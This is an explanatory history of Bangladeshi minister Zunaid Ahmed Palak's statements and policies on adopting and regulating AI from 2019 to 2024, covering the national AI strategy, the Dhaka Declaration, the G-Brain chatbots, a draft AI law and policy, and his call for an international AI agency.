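# Zunaid Ahmed Palak on adopting and regulating AI, 2019 to 2024

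## Palak's office and his early case for using AI, 2019 to 2022

Zunaid Ahmed Palak, born in 1980, is a Bangladeshi politician of the Awami League, which governed the country under Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina from 2009 until a mass uprising ousted her in August 2024. He entered parliament in 2009 as the member for Natore-3, a constituency in the north-west, and was state minister for information and communication technology (ICT) for ten years from January 2014. In that post he became one of the government's main voices on AI, arguing first that Bangladesh should adopt it quickly and later that the country should also regulate it.

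Palak's remarks on AI were part of a larger programme. Digital Bangladesh, which the Awami League announced in 2008, was a plan to put public services and the economy on digital systems. Its successor, Smart Bangladesh, aimed to make the country developed and technology-based by 2041. In UNB's *No one will lag behind in Smart Bangladesh* (2023), Palak lists its parts as smart citizens, a smart economy, smart government and a smart society. He tied both programmes to the "fourth industrial revolution", a common term for the economic change that people expect from AI, robotics and connected devices, following the changes brought by steam, electricity and computing. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, reached the general public only with ChatGPT in late November 2022. In 2019, Palak named more modest uses for AI, such as cheaper healthcare and better traffic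 management.

### What his office could decide

When Hasina's new cabinet took office on 7 January 2019, Palak received the ICT Division for the second time in a row, TechWorld Bangladesh reported. He was a state minister, one rank below a full minister, and served under Mustafa Jabbar, a technology entrepreneur who was the full minister for both telecommunications and ICT. In a reshuffle on 19 May 2019, Jabbar kept only posts and telecommunications and Palak took sole charge of the ICT Division, according to The Financial Express' *ICT Division now under Palak*.

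Palak took on posts and telecommunications only with the cabinet that was sworn in on 11 January 2024, a ceremony covered in Prothom Alo's *Prime Minister, cabinet members take oath* (2024). Jabbar had resigned before that month's election. Some biographies give Palak the wider title from 2014, which overstates his power. From 2019 to 2022 he ran the government's computing programmes but was not in charge of the telephone networks.

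Palak's ICT Division could write plans, pay for training, build software for other ministries and court foreign companies, but it could not pass a law or rewrite a school syllabus on its own. The timetables in its first plan for AI, the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Bangladesh* (2020), show these limits. They list the Law Ministry as lead in the year when new laws were to take effect, and the Labour Ministry as lead in three of the five years of retraining workers.

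### The early speeches

Palak's early speeches on AI survive mostly as a few paragraphs of news agency copy. BSS, the state agency, and UNB, a private one, often worked from official press releases, and their English contains errors. In March 2019, for example, BSS reported that he promoted "engineering technologies", where he surely said "emerging". Such reports probably get the gist right, but their exact wording is unreliable.

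He made that March speech on the 28th, at a job fair at Rajshahi University, in the west of the country. Forty IT companies were recruiting, and about 15,000 graduates attended. According to BSS's *Take preparation to face challenges of FIR* (2019), Palak told them that Bangladesh would "lag behind" if it failed to meet the challenge of the fourth industrial revolution (FIR) and use the opportunities that digital change would create. He added that the government was working to bring AI and connected devices into health, education and agriculture, to cut costs and improve services. Jabbar was still his senior at the time.

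On 4 October 2019 Palak spoke in New Delhi at a workshop called "Artificial Intelligence for All", part of the World Economic Forum's India Economic Summit. The audience included AI specialists from government and business. BSS (2019), working from a press release, reported that he said AI "can change the society" and could be used in health, education and traffic management. UNB reported that the ICT Division had prepared a preliminary draft of a national AI strategy, arguably the biggest news of the day, which BSS left out. UNB also reported that AI would soon enter the curriculum, where ICT was already compulsory from school to college.

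His best-attested statement of that year is a signed piece for the same summit, *By 2030, Bangladesh will be the 24th largest economy* (Palak, 2019). It describes Digital Bangladesh and its aims: skilled people, internet access for all, digital government and a bigger ICT industry. It mentions AI once, in a list of technologies in which the government was training professionals.

Palak's next reported remarks on AI, which appear to date from 2020, were also about training. Opening a "Frontier Technology" course by video link, he called the fourth industrial revolution a challenge and a huge opportunity. UNB, again drawing on a press release, reported 1,110 trainees in all, of whom 690 were in the first phase, studying 22 subjects that included AI, machine learning and data science. Palak also promised a permanent institute for frontier technology.

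At a launch on 26 February 2021, Palak described a state-funded project to build Bengali-language software (BSS, *Tech being developed so that robots can speak Bangla*, 2021). That September, while closing a national robotics contest for young people, he argued that robotics must have priority in building a digital economy (Tech Observer, *Robotics must be given priority to building a digital economy*, 2021).

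Palak made his most concrete proposal for AI in these years at a meeting with Omar Ishrak, then chairman of the chipmaker Intel, probably in late 2021. He asked for Intel's help in developing low-cost healthcare with AI and machine learning, and offered the country's 18,000 community clinics and 8,000 digital service centres as places to run it. Ishrak answered that such a service would depend on collecting patients' data, writing a standard guideline and connecting people with it. UNB reported the exchange but mentioned neither an agreement nor who would protect the data.

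By 2022 Palak was making the same case under a new label. At a Huawei congress that year, covered in UNB's *State Minister for ICT Zunaid Ahmed Palak*, he said Digital Bangladesh had been achieved, named Smart Bangladesh as the next goal, and predicted twenty years of rapid change in farming, schooling, health and transport. That September he asked Russia's ambassador for branch campuses of Russian technical universities, and they discussed Russian investment in robotics and AI.

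### Growth, jobs and the garment worker

Across these remarks, Palak argued that AI and automation would change work everywhere, whatever Bangladesh did. Countries that trained their people early would get the new work, and the others would fall behind. He argued that AI would bring Bangladesh growth and jobs if it moved in time, because it had a large young population (more than 500,000 university graduates a year, according to his article) and a government willing to pay for courses and computer labs.

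This had some basis. By the government's own figures, ICT exports rose fiftyfold, from $26 million in 2008 to $1.3 billion by the time of the Intel meeting. But the growth was slower than promised. In October 2019 Palak expected exports to reach $5 billion by 2021. By the time he met Ishrak, the target date had moved to 2025.

The harder problem is that the new jobs may not go to the people who lose the old ones. Bangladesh's exports depend on clothing, and sewing is the kind of repetitive manual work that machines threaten first. A study by a2i, a programme under Palak's ICT Division, found about 5.38 million jobs at risk within two decades across five industries. UNB reported that roughly 2.7 million of the jobs at risk by 2041 were in garments. Apparel Resources, a trade publication, put that at about 60 per cent of the sector's jobs.

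A garbled version of the figures appeared in The Daily Star (2019), which gave 5.38 million as the number of garment workers alone who would lose their jobs by 2030. If that were the same 60 per cent of garment workers, the industry would employ about nine million people, twice as many as the other version implies, so the lower figure is the one to use.

In one interview, apparently from 2020, Jacopo Dettoni of *fDi Magazine*, which covers foreign investment, asked Palak how a country that relied on garment-making would combine labour-intensive industry with automation. In the answer printed in *Minister for ICT hails Bangladesh's approach to Industry 4.0*, Palak instead discussed the world market for mobile apps and games, computer labs in schools, and the freelancers who already earned about $1 billion a year online and whom the government was "now reskilling". He promised another million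 ICT jobs within four years, but gave no figure for jobs lost and did not say what sewing-machine operators should do.

None of his other remarks described above includes such a figure either. He may have given one elsewhere, since officials discussed the subject openly. Jabbar raised it in January 2019, before taking his oath, in an interview for *Coping with automation to be one big challenge for new govt* (Bhuiyan, 2019). He said the change must not become "a threat for our huge workforce" and called for a middle path. Other officials sounded more like Palak. Apparel Resources reported that at the workshop where a2i presented its study, the industries minister told the audience to work together instead of fearing job losses, and a senior official in the Prime Minister's Office called it misleading to say that automation would put people out of work.

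Retraining is a fair answer in principle, but the programmes were too small. The frontier technology course had 1,110 places. The national strategy set an initial goal of training 50,000 people in emerging technologies within five years, fewer than two for every hundred garment jobs that a2i expected to be lost. Graduates at a job fair could also take up app development far more easily than garment workers with a few years of schooling.

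Online work was not obviously safe from automation either. *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Information Technology (IT)*, a 2021 study by the Centre for Policy Dialogue, a Dhaka think tank, opens with the warning that technology displaces workers. It examines the country's IT services, the industry Palak was counting on to create jobs. His answer to Dettoni works only if freelancing and outsourcing are harder to automate than sewing, and he gave no reason to think they are.

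### The National Strategy for AI

The strategy discusses jobs more frankly than Palak did. The ICT Division published it in March 2020 under the slogan "AI for Innovative Bangladesh". An earlier draft, still on a government site in 2023 as the Bangladesh Computer Council's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence of Bangladesh* (2023), has nearly the same text, but its timetable starts in 2019. Much of the thinking therefore dates from the year of the New Delhi speech.

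Its general aim was an "AI ecosystem" that would speed up the digitisation already under way. The ICT Division named seven priority sectors (one chapter announces eight and then lists seven): public services, manufacturing, agriculture, transport, education and skills, finance and trade, and health. For each it listed possible uses, for instance recognising crop disease from photographs or forecasting epidemics. Six "pillars" cut across the sectors:

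- research and development
- training and retraining workers
- data and digital infrastructure
- ethics, privacy, security and regulation
- money for start-ups
- the use of AI in industry

The plan included a national AI research centre and support for 1,000 AI start-ups within five years, but the government implemented it poorly.

On employment, the division conceded that populous countries with mostly low-skilled workers "might find it difficult to survive", and that adopting the new technologies would reduce the number of jobs at first. It proposed free or subsidised training for displaced workers, apprenticeships and small loans to start businesses. It also thought that Bangladesh's duty of only 1 per cent on imported machinery discouraged local firms from designing their own. If they did, it argued, machines would be cheaper and factories would expand faster, which could create jobs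 for people who had lost work. This argument is missing from the reports of Palak's speeches.

The optimistic claims that follow have weaker support. The division cited the World Economic Forum for its claim that AI would create more jobs than it displaced, but the cited article's headline was only that AI and robots could create "as many jobs as they displace". The division's growth forecasts came from consultancies' studies of rich countries.

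The pages on ethics and law are thin. The division set out a five-year plan, starting in 2020–21 with a data-sharing policy, a law on data ethics and privacy, and a policy on AI security. Seminars and public awareness work would follow in 2021–22, laws and enforcement in 2022–23, and guidelines for algorithms in 2023–24. The guidelines would include a "right to explanation", meaning that a person could ask why an automated system had reached a decision. The government would not form a legal committee or begin monitoring and regulation until the last year, 2024–25. That order is odd, since a legal committee would be most useful before the laws are written.

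According to a later chapter, no clear rules settled who was responsible when an AI system's decision went wrong. The chapter offers the European Union's data protection regulation as a model. The only sentence on AI safety is about avoiding accidents and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. The writing gives reason to doubt that anyone had thought hard about these passages. The opening defines AI as the ability of machines to perform "psychological errands", and one chapter calls the document an "R&D Strategic Plan", which is not its title. Both look like reworded text from another source.

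Still, Palak's division had written about privacy, explanation and liability by March 2020, yet the reports of his AI speeches from 2019 to 2022 contain almost nothing on any of them. Incomplete reporting must explain some of that gap. A news agency that left out a draft national strategy could easily have left out a line about regulation, and a UNB headline from about 2021 reports Palak's announcement that a draft law on data privacy and localisation (keeping data inside the country) was ready. His signed article of October 2019 is harder to explain this way, because it did not pass through a reporter. It gave the capacity of the country's submarine cables and the number of its mobile subscriptions but did not mention rules for AI.

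## Generative AI in government: the Dhaka Declaration and G-Brain, from 2023

Palak's case for AI rested partly on freelancers, and ChatGPT could do some of the work they sold. In *ChatGPT*, a February newspaper article, Ahmed (2023) put the number of freelancers in the country at 650,000 and asked several entrepreneurs how ChatGPT would affect them. Khalid Farhan, who runs a marketing agency, expected it to take over data entry, graphic design and the other cheap work that many of them did. Raisul Kabir, head of the software company Brain Station 23, was more hopeful. He thought average workers would perform better with it, though it might also do some of the drafting that junior programmers did.

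Ahmed did not quote Palak, and hardly anything the minister said in 2023 about ChatGPT and freelancers or schools survives. Bangladesh Post's *IT freelances will be diving force of Smart Bangladesh* (2023) reports that he called freelancers and entrepreneurs the driving force of Smart Bangladesh at a ceremony on 1 February to give out laptops and certificates. An undated BSS report, possibly of the same speech, adds that skilled young people could earn billions of dollars from abroad. In that report, Palak named AI as one of four technologies that the prime minister's ICT adviser wanted the country to emphasise. He still treated AI as a field for young Bangladeshis to enter, and seemingly not as a threat to work they already had.

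On 14 September 2023, closing a short course on start-ups in Rajshahi, Palak promised that people would get every government service on a smartphone and no longer need to visit a government office (BSS, 2023). His ministry's two big AI projects of the next ten months, a conference and a chatbot platform, both grew out of this idea, though he did not mention generative AI when he made the promise.

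### The Dhaka conference and digital public infrastructure

On 30 and 31 October 2023, a2i and the ICT Division held a conference called "DPI and AI for Zero Digital Divide" at the InterContinental hotel in Dhaka. DPI stands for digital public infrastructure, shared digital systems on which a government and private companies can build services. The *Digital Public Infrastructure Brochure* (2023) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, refers to "interoperable digital building blocks at a societal scale". Interoperable systems can exchange information even when different bodies run them.

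a2i's *DPI & AI for #ZeroDigitalDivide* (2024) lists the foundations as identification, payments and data exchange. Suppose a farmer applies for a subsidy. She proves who she is with a digital identity, the agriculture office fetches her land record from another office through the data exchange, and the money reaches her phone through the payment system. Without shared systems, each office builds its own and asks her for the same papers again.

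Some people at the time used the term DPI much more loosely. A Daily Star report on the opening day, republished by Asia News Network as *Focus on AI to bridge digital divide* (2023), also counts internet access, open data, cybersecurity and open-source software as DPI, a definition that would cover almost any government computing project.

A chatbot with no access to identity records and payment systems can only give information. If engineers connect it to them, it can act on a person's case, but a wrong answer or a leak then does far more damage.

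Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the Indian company Infosys, spoke about interoperable software, and Siim Sikkut, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, presented X-Road, Estonia's data exchange. Palak's opening speech was mostly about access and identity. He praised the more than 9,000 digital centres, many run by women, that brought services to villages. His next goal was the "Smart Bangladesh Stack", a set of shared systems that would give people more ways to prove their identity online, according to The Business Standard's *Digital Public Infrastructure must be inclusive, and open to all, Palak says*.

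Palak joined the panel at that day's ministerial session on responsible AI, where Geoff Mulgan of University College London gave the keynote. The official account, a2i (2023), gives the panel's subject as digital equality but does not record what Palak said about responsible AI. The conference also had 14 special sessions, eight on digital public infrastructure and six on AI. Going by their titles, all six AI sessions were about using AI, in online shopping, finance, public services, education, health and energy. The organisers' stated aims included "regulatory guardrails and data security", but they gave neither its own session.

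### The ten points of the Dhaka Declaration

Palak presented the Dhaka Declaration at the closing ceremony on 31 October. News coverage adds little to the official version. BSS's *'Dhaka Declaration 2023' placed to build digital discrimination-free world* (2023) cites a press release, and UNB printed a2i's *ICT State Minister announced 10-point ‘Dhaka Declaration-2023’ to build a digital world* (2023) almost word for word. Later, a2i published the declaration in full.

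| Point | Promise | Bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Equity in digital access | Equal access to technology, whatever a person's location or income | None |
| 2. Harnessing the power of DPI and AI | Secure, reliable and affordable systems, and a search for uses of AI in every part of life | Promotes it |
| 3. Responsible AI for global benefits | Transparency, accountability, inclusivity and less bias | Mostly safeguards |
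| 4. Collaboration, partnership and alliances | Shared knowledge and resources among governments, business, academia and civil society | None |
| 5. North-South and South-South cooperation | Digital technology within reach of people everywhere | None |
| 6. Education and digital literacy | Training in digital skills | None |
| 7. Inclusion for frugal innovation | Inventions that meet the needs of children, poor people and disabled people | None |
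| 8. Financial inclusion | Wider access to finance, with help from new financial technology | None |
| 9. Technological framework for responsible AI | Regulation that puts safety and fairness first and also promotes innovation | Safeguards and promotion |
| 10. Gender inclusivity | Equal opportunities and an equal part in decisions | None |

Seven of the Dhaka Declaration's ten points are not specifically about AI. Most of the declaration is about access to technology, a familiar subject for Palak.

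The declaration includes safeguards, but they are vague. The most demanding one requires AI to extend human capabilities and "not constrain them in any form", which is too broad to apply to an actual system. The organisers set no deadline and named no body to check whether anyone kept the promises. They wrote as "we" throughout, but a2i's accounts name only attendees, not signatory governments. The declaration is a weaker plan than the ICT Division's own 2020 strategy, which at least had a timetable.

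None of the declaration's ten points mentions privacy or personal data, although a government website had leaked citizens' birth and death records less than four months earlier. According to Biometric Update's trade-press report on the conference, *Bangladesh eyes inclusive DPI, AI ecosystem to leverage sustainable devt*, the leak had led to strong calls for a body to oversee personal data. People who want to connect identity, payments and records need to address that concern, but the closest the declaration comes is its mention of "secure, reliable" systems.

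The Dhaka Declaration moved Palak's public position a little. It included accountability and bias, which hardly appear in reports of his earlier speeches on AI, and he presented it himself. In his closing remarks he spoke of "people-friendly AI" and promised to hold the conference every year. The next one would have been in October 2024, two months after the government collapsed.

### G-Brain

G-Brain, short for "government brain", was the ministry's attempt to use generative AI in public services. Palak launched it on 3 July 2024 in the Bangladesh Computer Council's auditorium in Dhaka. Earlier that year, he had called it "our most ambitious initiative" in a speech in Geneva, recorded in ITU's *AI Governance Day*.

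The public got a website with three chatbots: ConstitutionGPT, BudgetGPT and StartupGPT. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", the type of language model behind ChatGPT. Users could ask questions on each subject or request writing such as an article, according to The Daily Messenger's *National AI GPT tool GBrain launched* (2024). Neither that report nor the other detailed account of the launch, The Business Post's *G-Brain launched to harness AI for 4IR* (2024), suggests that G-Brain could handle an application or look up a person's file.

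Accounts differ slightly on who built G-Brain. The Daily Messenger said Orion Informatics, a private company, built it with technical support from the ICT Division, while The Business Post said the ICT Division led the work. Palak called it a partnership of government, business and academia. The academic partner was presumably Bangladesh University, a private university in Dhaka, since the chairman of its trustees spoke at the launch.

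The Business Post wrote that the developers had used their "own unique toolsets", but neither newspaper named a language model or the documents the chatbots drew on for their answers. A team can train a model from scratch, which is very expensive, or give an existing one a set of texts to consult. Each of the three chatbots covered a narrow subject, which makes the cheaper method seem much more likely, though this is a guess.

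Whether G-Brain relied on a foreign company's model matters because Palak presented it as a step towards technological independence. "We aim to build our capabilities using our own technology," he said at the launch. A foreign owner could change the model, raise its price or withdraw it, and users' questions might be sent abroad.

In the same speech he said that Bangladesh had set up its own data centre using the cloud of the American company Oracle, and that the centre held all the data of the country and its citizens. A government can run foreign software in its own building and still control where the data sits, but this gives it much less independence than having its own technology. Palak did not distinguish between the two.

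He said that G-Brain would later move to the National Data Center, but it is not clear whether it did. A later government began using the centre's "long-unused" graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, in January 2026, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Bangladesh expands high-performance computing for research and AI*.

### Would it replace the government office?

Palak wanted digital systems to replace the queues and paper forms of traditional government services, and G-Brain was part of that plan. UNB's *Govt moves toward 100% paperless services for Smart Bangladesh by 2041* describes an official document, presented to Parliament around the time of the 2024–25 budget, that set the goal of making every government service paperless, personalised and available on demand. Under "Mission Government Brain", the document listed personalised learning and chatbots for investors, law,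 health and climate. At G-Brain's launch, Palak promised to add features for education, health, investment and the Annual Development Programme, the government's yearly list of public investment projects.

Even the longer list consists of subjects to ask about, not tasks such as booking a medical appointment or paying for treatment. To replace the office, G-Brain would have needed the shared identity, payment and record systems that the Dhaka conference was about, and officials who worked digitally. The same document shows that this was far off. The government had connected 18,434 offices to one network, but only 273 officers were using the new electronic signatures, and a digital service system for local government covered nine municipalities and one city corporation.

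There is no good evidence that the public used G-Brain. The two launch reports give no number of users, and neither describes a citizen who got something done with it. The government fell about a month after the launch, so G-Brain had little time to find an audience. By contrast, when a later government unveiled a Bengali-language AI platform called kagoj.ai in December 2025, an official said that around 4,000 people had tested it over two weeks (The Daily Star's *Government introduces Bangla-based AI platform and new font for official use*). That is a tiny share of a country of about 170 million people.

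Palak also said at the launch that officials had talked with the education ministry about teaching AI in secondary schools. Nearly five years earlier, in October 2019, he had said that AI would soon enter the curriculum.

### The minister as promoter and regulator

At the G-Brain launch, Palak also said the government was working with the law ministry on an AI law to deal with the technology's risks.

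There is a decent case for having one ministry both adopt and regulate AI. Bangladesh probably had few officials who understood language models, and the ICT Division was the natural place to find them. People who have built a chatbot also know better than most lawyers how one can fail. Even with both jobs, Palak could not legislate alone.

Strict rules would have applied to his own project first. A duty to publish error rates, or to let outsiders test a public system before its release, might have delayed G-Brain or embarrassed the people who had just praised it. A minister in that position could honestly prefer a law aimed at criminals and foreign companies if he thought his own system was harmless.

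Language models sometimes give false answers confidently, and someone who asked G-Brain's ConstitutionGPT how long the police could hold a relative might have acted on a wrong answer. Neither launch report records Palak saying anything about mistakes, what happened to the questions people typed in, or who would check the answers. He promised regular updates to make the platform more "user-friendly".

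Palak gave assurances that citizens' data was stored safely, but the leak of July 2023 gave people reason to doubt this. To his credit, he did not try to play down the leak. The Daily Star reported his view that there was "no scope to evade responsibility". But taking responsibility after a leak does not replace having someone outside the ministry look for weaknesses beforehand.

Under his own division's 2020 strategy, guidelines for algorithms were due in 2023–24, the financial year that ended three days before the launch. Neither newspaper mentions any such guidelines in its account of G-Brain.

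## Calls for an AI law and an international agency, 2024

Ministers had been discussing an AI law for about five months when Palak mentioned one at the G-Brain launch in July 2024. Anisul Huq, the law minister, set the timetable and answered most of the questions, so the law was not mainly Palak's project. The two men usually appeared together, which makes it easy to credit Palak with Huq's statements.

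They met on 21 March 2024 at the Secretariat, the seat of government in Dhaka. Afterwards Huq told journalists that they had decided to draft a law on AI and would finish the draft by September. According to Prothom Alo's *Draft of law on AI likely by September, says law minister*, he would not describe the outline because it might still change. Asked what the law would achieve, he said "we are yet to know how much control we have" but added that it would protect human rights.

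Palak called the decision timely and credited Huq with it. He said Huq had asked him in February what he thought about AI and how ready the country was to legislate. Palak had then consulted the government's technology adviser and people who had studied the subject. They concluded that Bangladesh could not "bypass artificial intelligence" if it wanted a smart economy and smart government by 2041.

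That is a better reason for using AI than for regulating it. Perhaps he meant that the country would use AI anyway and so needed rules. But he named no harm that the law would prevent, either in Prothom Alo's account or in *Draft of law on AI and its use to be formulated by September*, a nearly identical report that gives the date.

### The 4 April meeting

Two weeks later he did name one. On 4 April Palak chaired a meeting about the law at the telecommunications regulator's building in Dhaka, where about 26 people from industry and academia gave their views. According to The Business Standard's *Draft by Sept to enact law checking AI misuse* (2024), he told them that AI could make work more accurate and efficient, but that "many crimes are taking place by using deepfake voice or video content". A deepfake is an image, recording or video fabricated with AI to look or sound real. The law would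 protect people from such material and help punish offenders. Palak also wanted the public to know more about the risks.

Palak said the law would have four priorities: regulation, innovation, facilitation (making AI easier to use) and collaboration. Only regulation would restrict anyone, as the other three belong to the case for adopting AI that he had been making since 2019.

The priorities would not have helped a judge much. In press accounts of the meeting, Palak did not define a deepfake, propose a penalty or name an enforcer. Cloning a man's voice to ask his mother for money is fraud whether or not a law mentions AI. A deepfake law matters more where existing offences fit badly, such as a fake sex video that the maker never tries to sell or a fake speech by a candidate two days before a vote, and it also has to leave room for satire.

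Bangladesh already had a Cyber Security Act, passed in 2023 to replace a Digital Security Act that the authorities had used against journalists and government critics. The authorities could have used a vague new offence of spreading harmful AI content in the same way, since officials would have had to decide which content was harmful and which was fake.

Huq's remarks that day are in tension. The Business Standard reported his warning that overregulation must not limit what the country could gain from AI. But in The Financial Express' *Final draft of AI law will be ready by September*, which draws on a law ministry press release, he says the law should start out flexible yet be "a little tougher on the controls". These positions are consistent if he meant light rules for companies and stiff penalties for misuse, though he did not say so. He also said there was "nothing to be afraid of".

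The same article quotes Huq as saying that, given how AI was progressing, "there is no way to legislate it". He most likely said there was no way *but* to legislate, and a translator dropped a word, since the minister was speaking at a meeting about legislation and UNB reported that he stressed that a law was inevitable.

Huq said that the government had sent earlier laws to stakeholders as finished drafts, but this time would listen to them before drafting the law. The Daily Observer reported that he promised to meet them again before completing the final draft in September.

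The day before the meeting, the anti-corruption group Transparency International Bangladesh and the free-expression group Article 19 issued a joint statement, which DigiBangla Tech covered. They welcomed the government's plan to write an AI policy, but complained that the government had not involved any organisation working on civil rights in drafting or reviewing it. The Business Standard described the speakers on 4 April as representatives of industry and academia, which is consistent with that complaint.

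### The draft National AI Policy 2024

Huq wanted the law to match the draft National AI Policy 2024, which Palak's ICT Division had written earlier in the year. Such a policy sets goals for ministries, while a law creates duties and penalties that courts can enforce. Huq said there was no point in a law that went outside the policy, or in a policy that broke the law. So the government would have based the Act on a draft it never finalised, as Hasan notes in *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services*.

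The ICT Division built the draft on six principles. At the 4 April meeting, stakeholders urged the government to adopt six others, which they called international. Their list matches six of the seven requirements in the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, leaving out only accountability. The lists overlap a good deal:

| Principle in the draft policy | Closest principle that stakeholders urged |
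|---|---|
| Social equity, equality and fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Transparency and accountability | Transparency |
| Safety, security and robustness | Technical robustness and safety |
| Sustainability | Social and environmental well-being |
| Human-centred AI | Human agency and oversight |
| Partnership and collaboration | None |
| None | Privacy and data governance |

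The important gap in the draft is privacy, which the Dhaka Declaration had also left out five months earlier. The draft does cover data elsewhere. According to The Daily Star's *Govt drafts AI policy to tap its potential, tackle concerns*, the ICT Division planned a new national AI strategy, updated every two years, that would cover how long to keep data, who owns it and how systems exchange it. But those rules are mostly about managing data, and an agency can follow all of them while collecting far more about people than it needs.

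The ICT Division listed "data governance and surveillance" among the areas where Bangladesh should adopt AI, along with farming, health, education, transport and the courts. Transparency International Bangladesh and Article 19 objected to clause 4.2.6, on AI surveillance, and warned of danger to citizens' personal information.

The ICT Division proposed an independent National AI Center of Excellence to coordinate AI projects, measure their social, economic and environmental effects, and keep any regulation proportional to the risk. Risk-based regulation puts more rules on a system that helps decide who gets bail than on one that recommends songs. A high-level advisory council would guide the centre's work. The two rights groups pointed out that nearly all the council's members, including its chairman, would represent government agencies. Those agencies would run many of the projects, so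 the council would have had little reason to stop a bad one.

In The Daily Star's *An Overview of Bangladesh National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2024*, a corporate lawyer noted that the draft also proposes a committee to monitor ethical problems in public and private uses of AI. The lawyer mostly criticised omissions. The draft has no details on AI in defence or national security and no significant guidance on organised cybercrime, although thieves had hacked the country's own central bank. The lack of guidance on cybercrime is surprising because Palak repeatedly raised AI crime as a concern.

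### "A major threat to human civilization"

Palak gave his strongest warning about AI on 17 May 2024, at an event in Dhaka for World Telecommunication and Information Society Day. Risingbd's *Artificial Intelligence is a big threat to civilization* (2024) reported him saying that AI would make life easier but "will be a major threat to human civilization". The article gives the remark only in indirect speech and in English, although the quotation marks in the headline suggest his own words.

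No Bengali version of the remark seems to be available. In Bengali, as in English, "will be a threat" and "could be a threat" differ by a word or so, and a reporter summarising a speech can easily lose the difference. Risingbd's single short article is good evidence that Palak said something about AI and civilisation, but weak evidence that he predicted a disaster.

There is no sign that Palak, in calling AI a threat to civilisation, meant what some people mean by it, that humans could lose control of very capable systems or that someone could use AI to make weapons that kill millions. In the next lines of the article he turns to a law on the "adverse effects" of AI and then to broadband policy. In his other speeches that spring, the dangers he described were deepfakes, crime and false information. A national law against misuse is a reasonable response to those dangers, but it would be a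 very poor safeguard against losing control of AI.

Palak was most likely talking, in stronger terms, about the misuse he described everywhere else. He launched a government chatbot seven weeks after his own warning and did not act as if he expected catastrophe. Huq had also told the April meeting not to be afraid. But Palak's later call for an international agency would fit a larger fear, and Bangladesh's diplomats had spoken of "profound risks to society and humanity".

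### Geneva

On 29 May Palak spoke in Geneva at AI Governance Day, which the UN agency ITU held before its annual AI for Good summit. In an ITU survey, 85 per cent of responding member states had not yet established AI regulations.

Besides promoting G-Brain, he described how a start-up had recently demonstrated AI by making his "digital twin", a computer-generated double. According to ITU, he called it "fascinating and eye-opening" and thought the technology could help in education and training. He then warned about a fake photograph of a cyclone's aftermath. He said deepfakes and false information could harm "social harmony, public safety and the credibility of our institutions". That wording comes from ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Snapshot 2024* (2024); the agency's longer report on the day mistakenly has "AI defects" instead of "deepfakes". He called for ethical guidelines and regulatory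 frameworks so that people would use AI responsibly.

Palak's two examples, a digital double of a minister and a deepfake of a minister, can come from the same software. They differ in whether the minister agreed to it and whether the audience knows. A workable law would have to address consent and deception, because a ban on the technique would also have outlawed the demonstration Palak enjoyed. He came close to making this point in Geneva.

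He also proposed an international AI governance agency with an advisory board. Only an outline of the proposal is on record, and he is not known to have proposed any powers for the agency, such as inspecting companies, licensing models or issuing fines.

The Permanent Mission of Bangladesh to the UN had already proposed "a global, non-profit International Agency for AI" in an undated statement. The statement probably dates from 2023, because it endorsed remarks that Cuba had made for the G77, a group of developing countries that Cuba chaired that year. Under the proposal, governments, large technology companies, non-profits and academics would guide the agency, which would bring them together to write frameworks, policies and guidelines for developing and overseeing AI.

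The proposed agency would have been a forum for discussing AI and drafting guidelines, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency, which people often suggest as a model for AI, sends inspectors into nuclear sites. Bangladesh's proposal would also have let the big AI companies help guide the agency that wrote their guidelines.

Even a weak international agency had some appeal for a country like Bangladesh. Bangladeshi courts could jail a man in Dhaka who made a deepfake, but they had little power over the American or Chinese company that wrote the software. An international agency would at least have given Bangladesh a say in what such companies should do.

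Nobody appears to have taken up Palak's proposal. The UN's advisory body on AI considered the general idea in its final report that September, in a short section headed "An international AI agency?". But its recommendations, which included an AI office in the UN Secretariat and a global fund, were for "light institutional mechanisms", according to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity press release*. By July 2026 the UN had a 40-member scientific panel, a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a new commission of political and business leaders, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*. Together these do some of what Bangladesh had asked for, but none of them is the international agency Palak proposed.

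### The Unesco consultation

Palak returned to the subject of international cooperation at a meeting in Dhaka on how ready Bangladesh was for AI, which the ICT Division and a2i held with Unesco, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The meeting took place on 10 July 2024, a week after the G-Brain launch and in the same auditorium. BSS's *National stakeholder consultation on AI Readiness of Bangladesh held* (2024), published that day, described the event as happening "today", while The Daily Star's *AI’s ethical challenges require a multifaceted approach* says only that it took place "recently".

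Unesco's member states had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and a readiness assessment examines whether a country has the laws, skills and infrastructure to follow it. In its article on the draft policy, The Daily Star cited an International Monetary Fund index of AI preparedness that scored Bangladesh at 0.38, close to Pakistan's 0.37 but below India's 0.49.

Palak called for a "multifaceted approach" of policy, regulation and international cooperation, and said AI should narrow the digital divide instead of widening inequalities. These remarks come from a press release and are more general than what he had said in April. Neither The Daily Star nor BSS mentions the September deadline for the Act, then less than three months away. Bangla Outlook's *National consultation held to assess AI readiness of Bangladesh* (2024) mentions ongoing work on AI laws, but attributes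 that to a2i's project director. The assessment continued after Palak left office, and officials unveiled the finished report in November 2025, according to BSS's *First national AI readiness assessment report unveiled* (2025).

### Were the fakes made with AI?

In their case for regulation, the ministers cited fake pictures of a software park in Jashore, in the south-west, and the fake cyclone photograph. The evidence for the cyclone photograph is much better.

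Accounts of the Jashore story differ. The Financial Express attributes it to Huq, who said that AI-generated photos of the Sheikh Hasina Software Technology Park had circulated on social media. The Business Standard describes a deepfaked video that presented a newly built ICT park as abandoned. It does not name the park, and it puts the example among Palak's remarks without clearly attributing it to him. UNB reports that Palak mentioned fake images on social media, but it does not mention a park. All three are probably describing the same incident, though "newly built" is an odd description of the Jashore park, which opened in 2017.

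No fact-checker seems to have published a check of the Jashore pictures, and neither minister is reported as saying how anyone knew that AI had made them. They may well have been fakes, but the government had an obvious interest in dismissing pictures of an empty building, because it had built the park, named it after the prime minister and promoted it as a success of Digital Bangladesh. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, officials can more easily dismiss a genuine picture, an effect researchers call the "liar's dividend". This is a serious problem for a law that punishes fakes, because someone who photographed a government failure could have to prove that the photograph was real.

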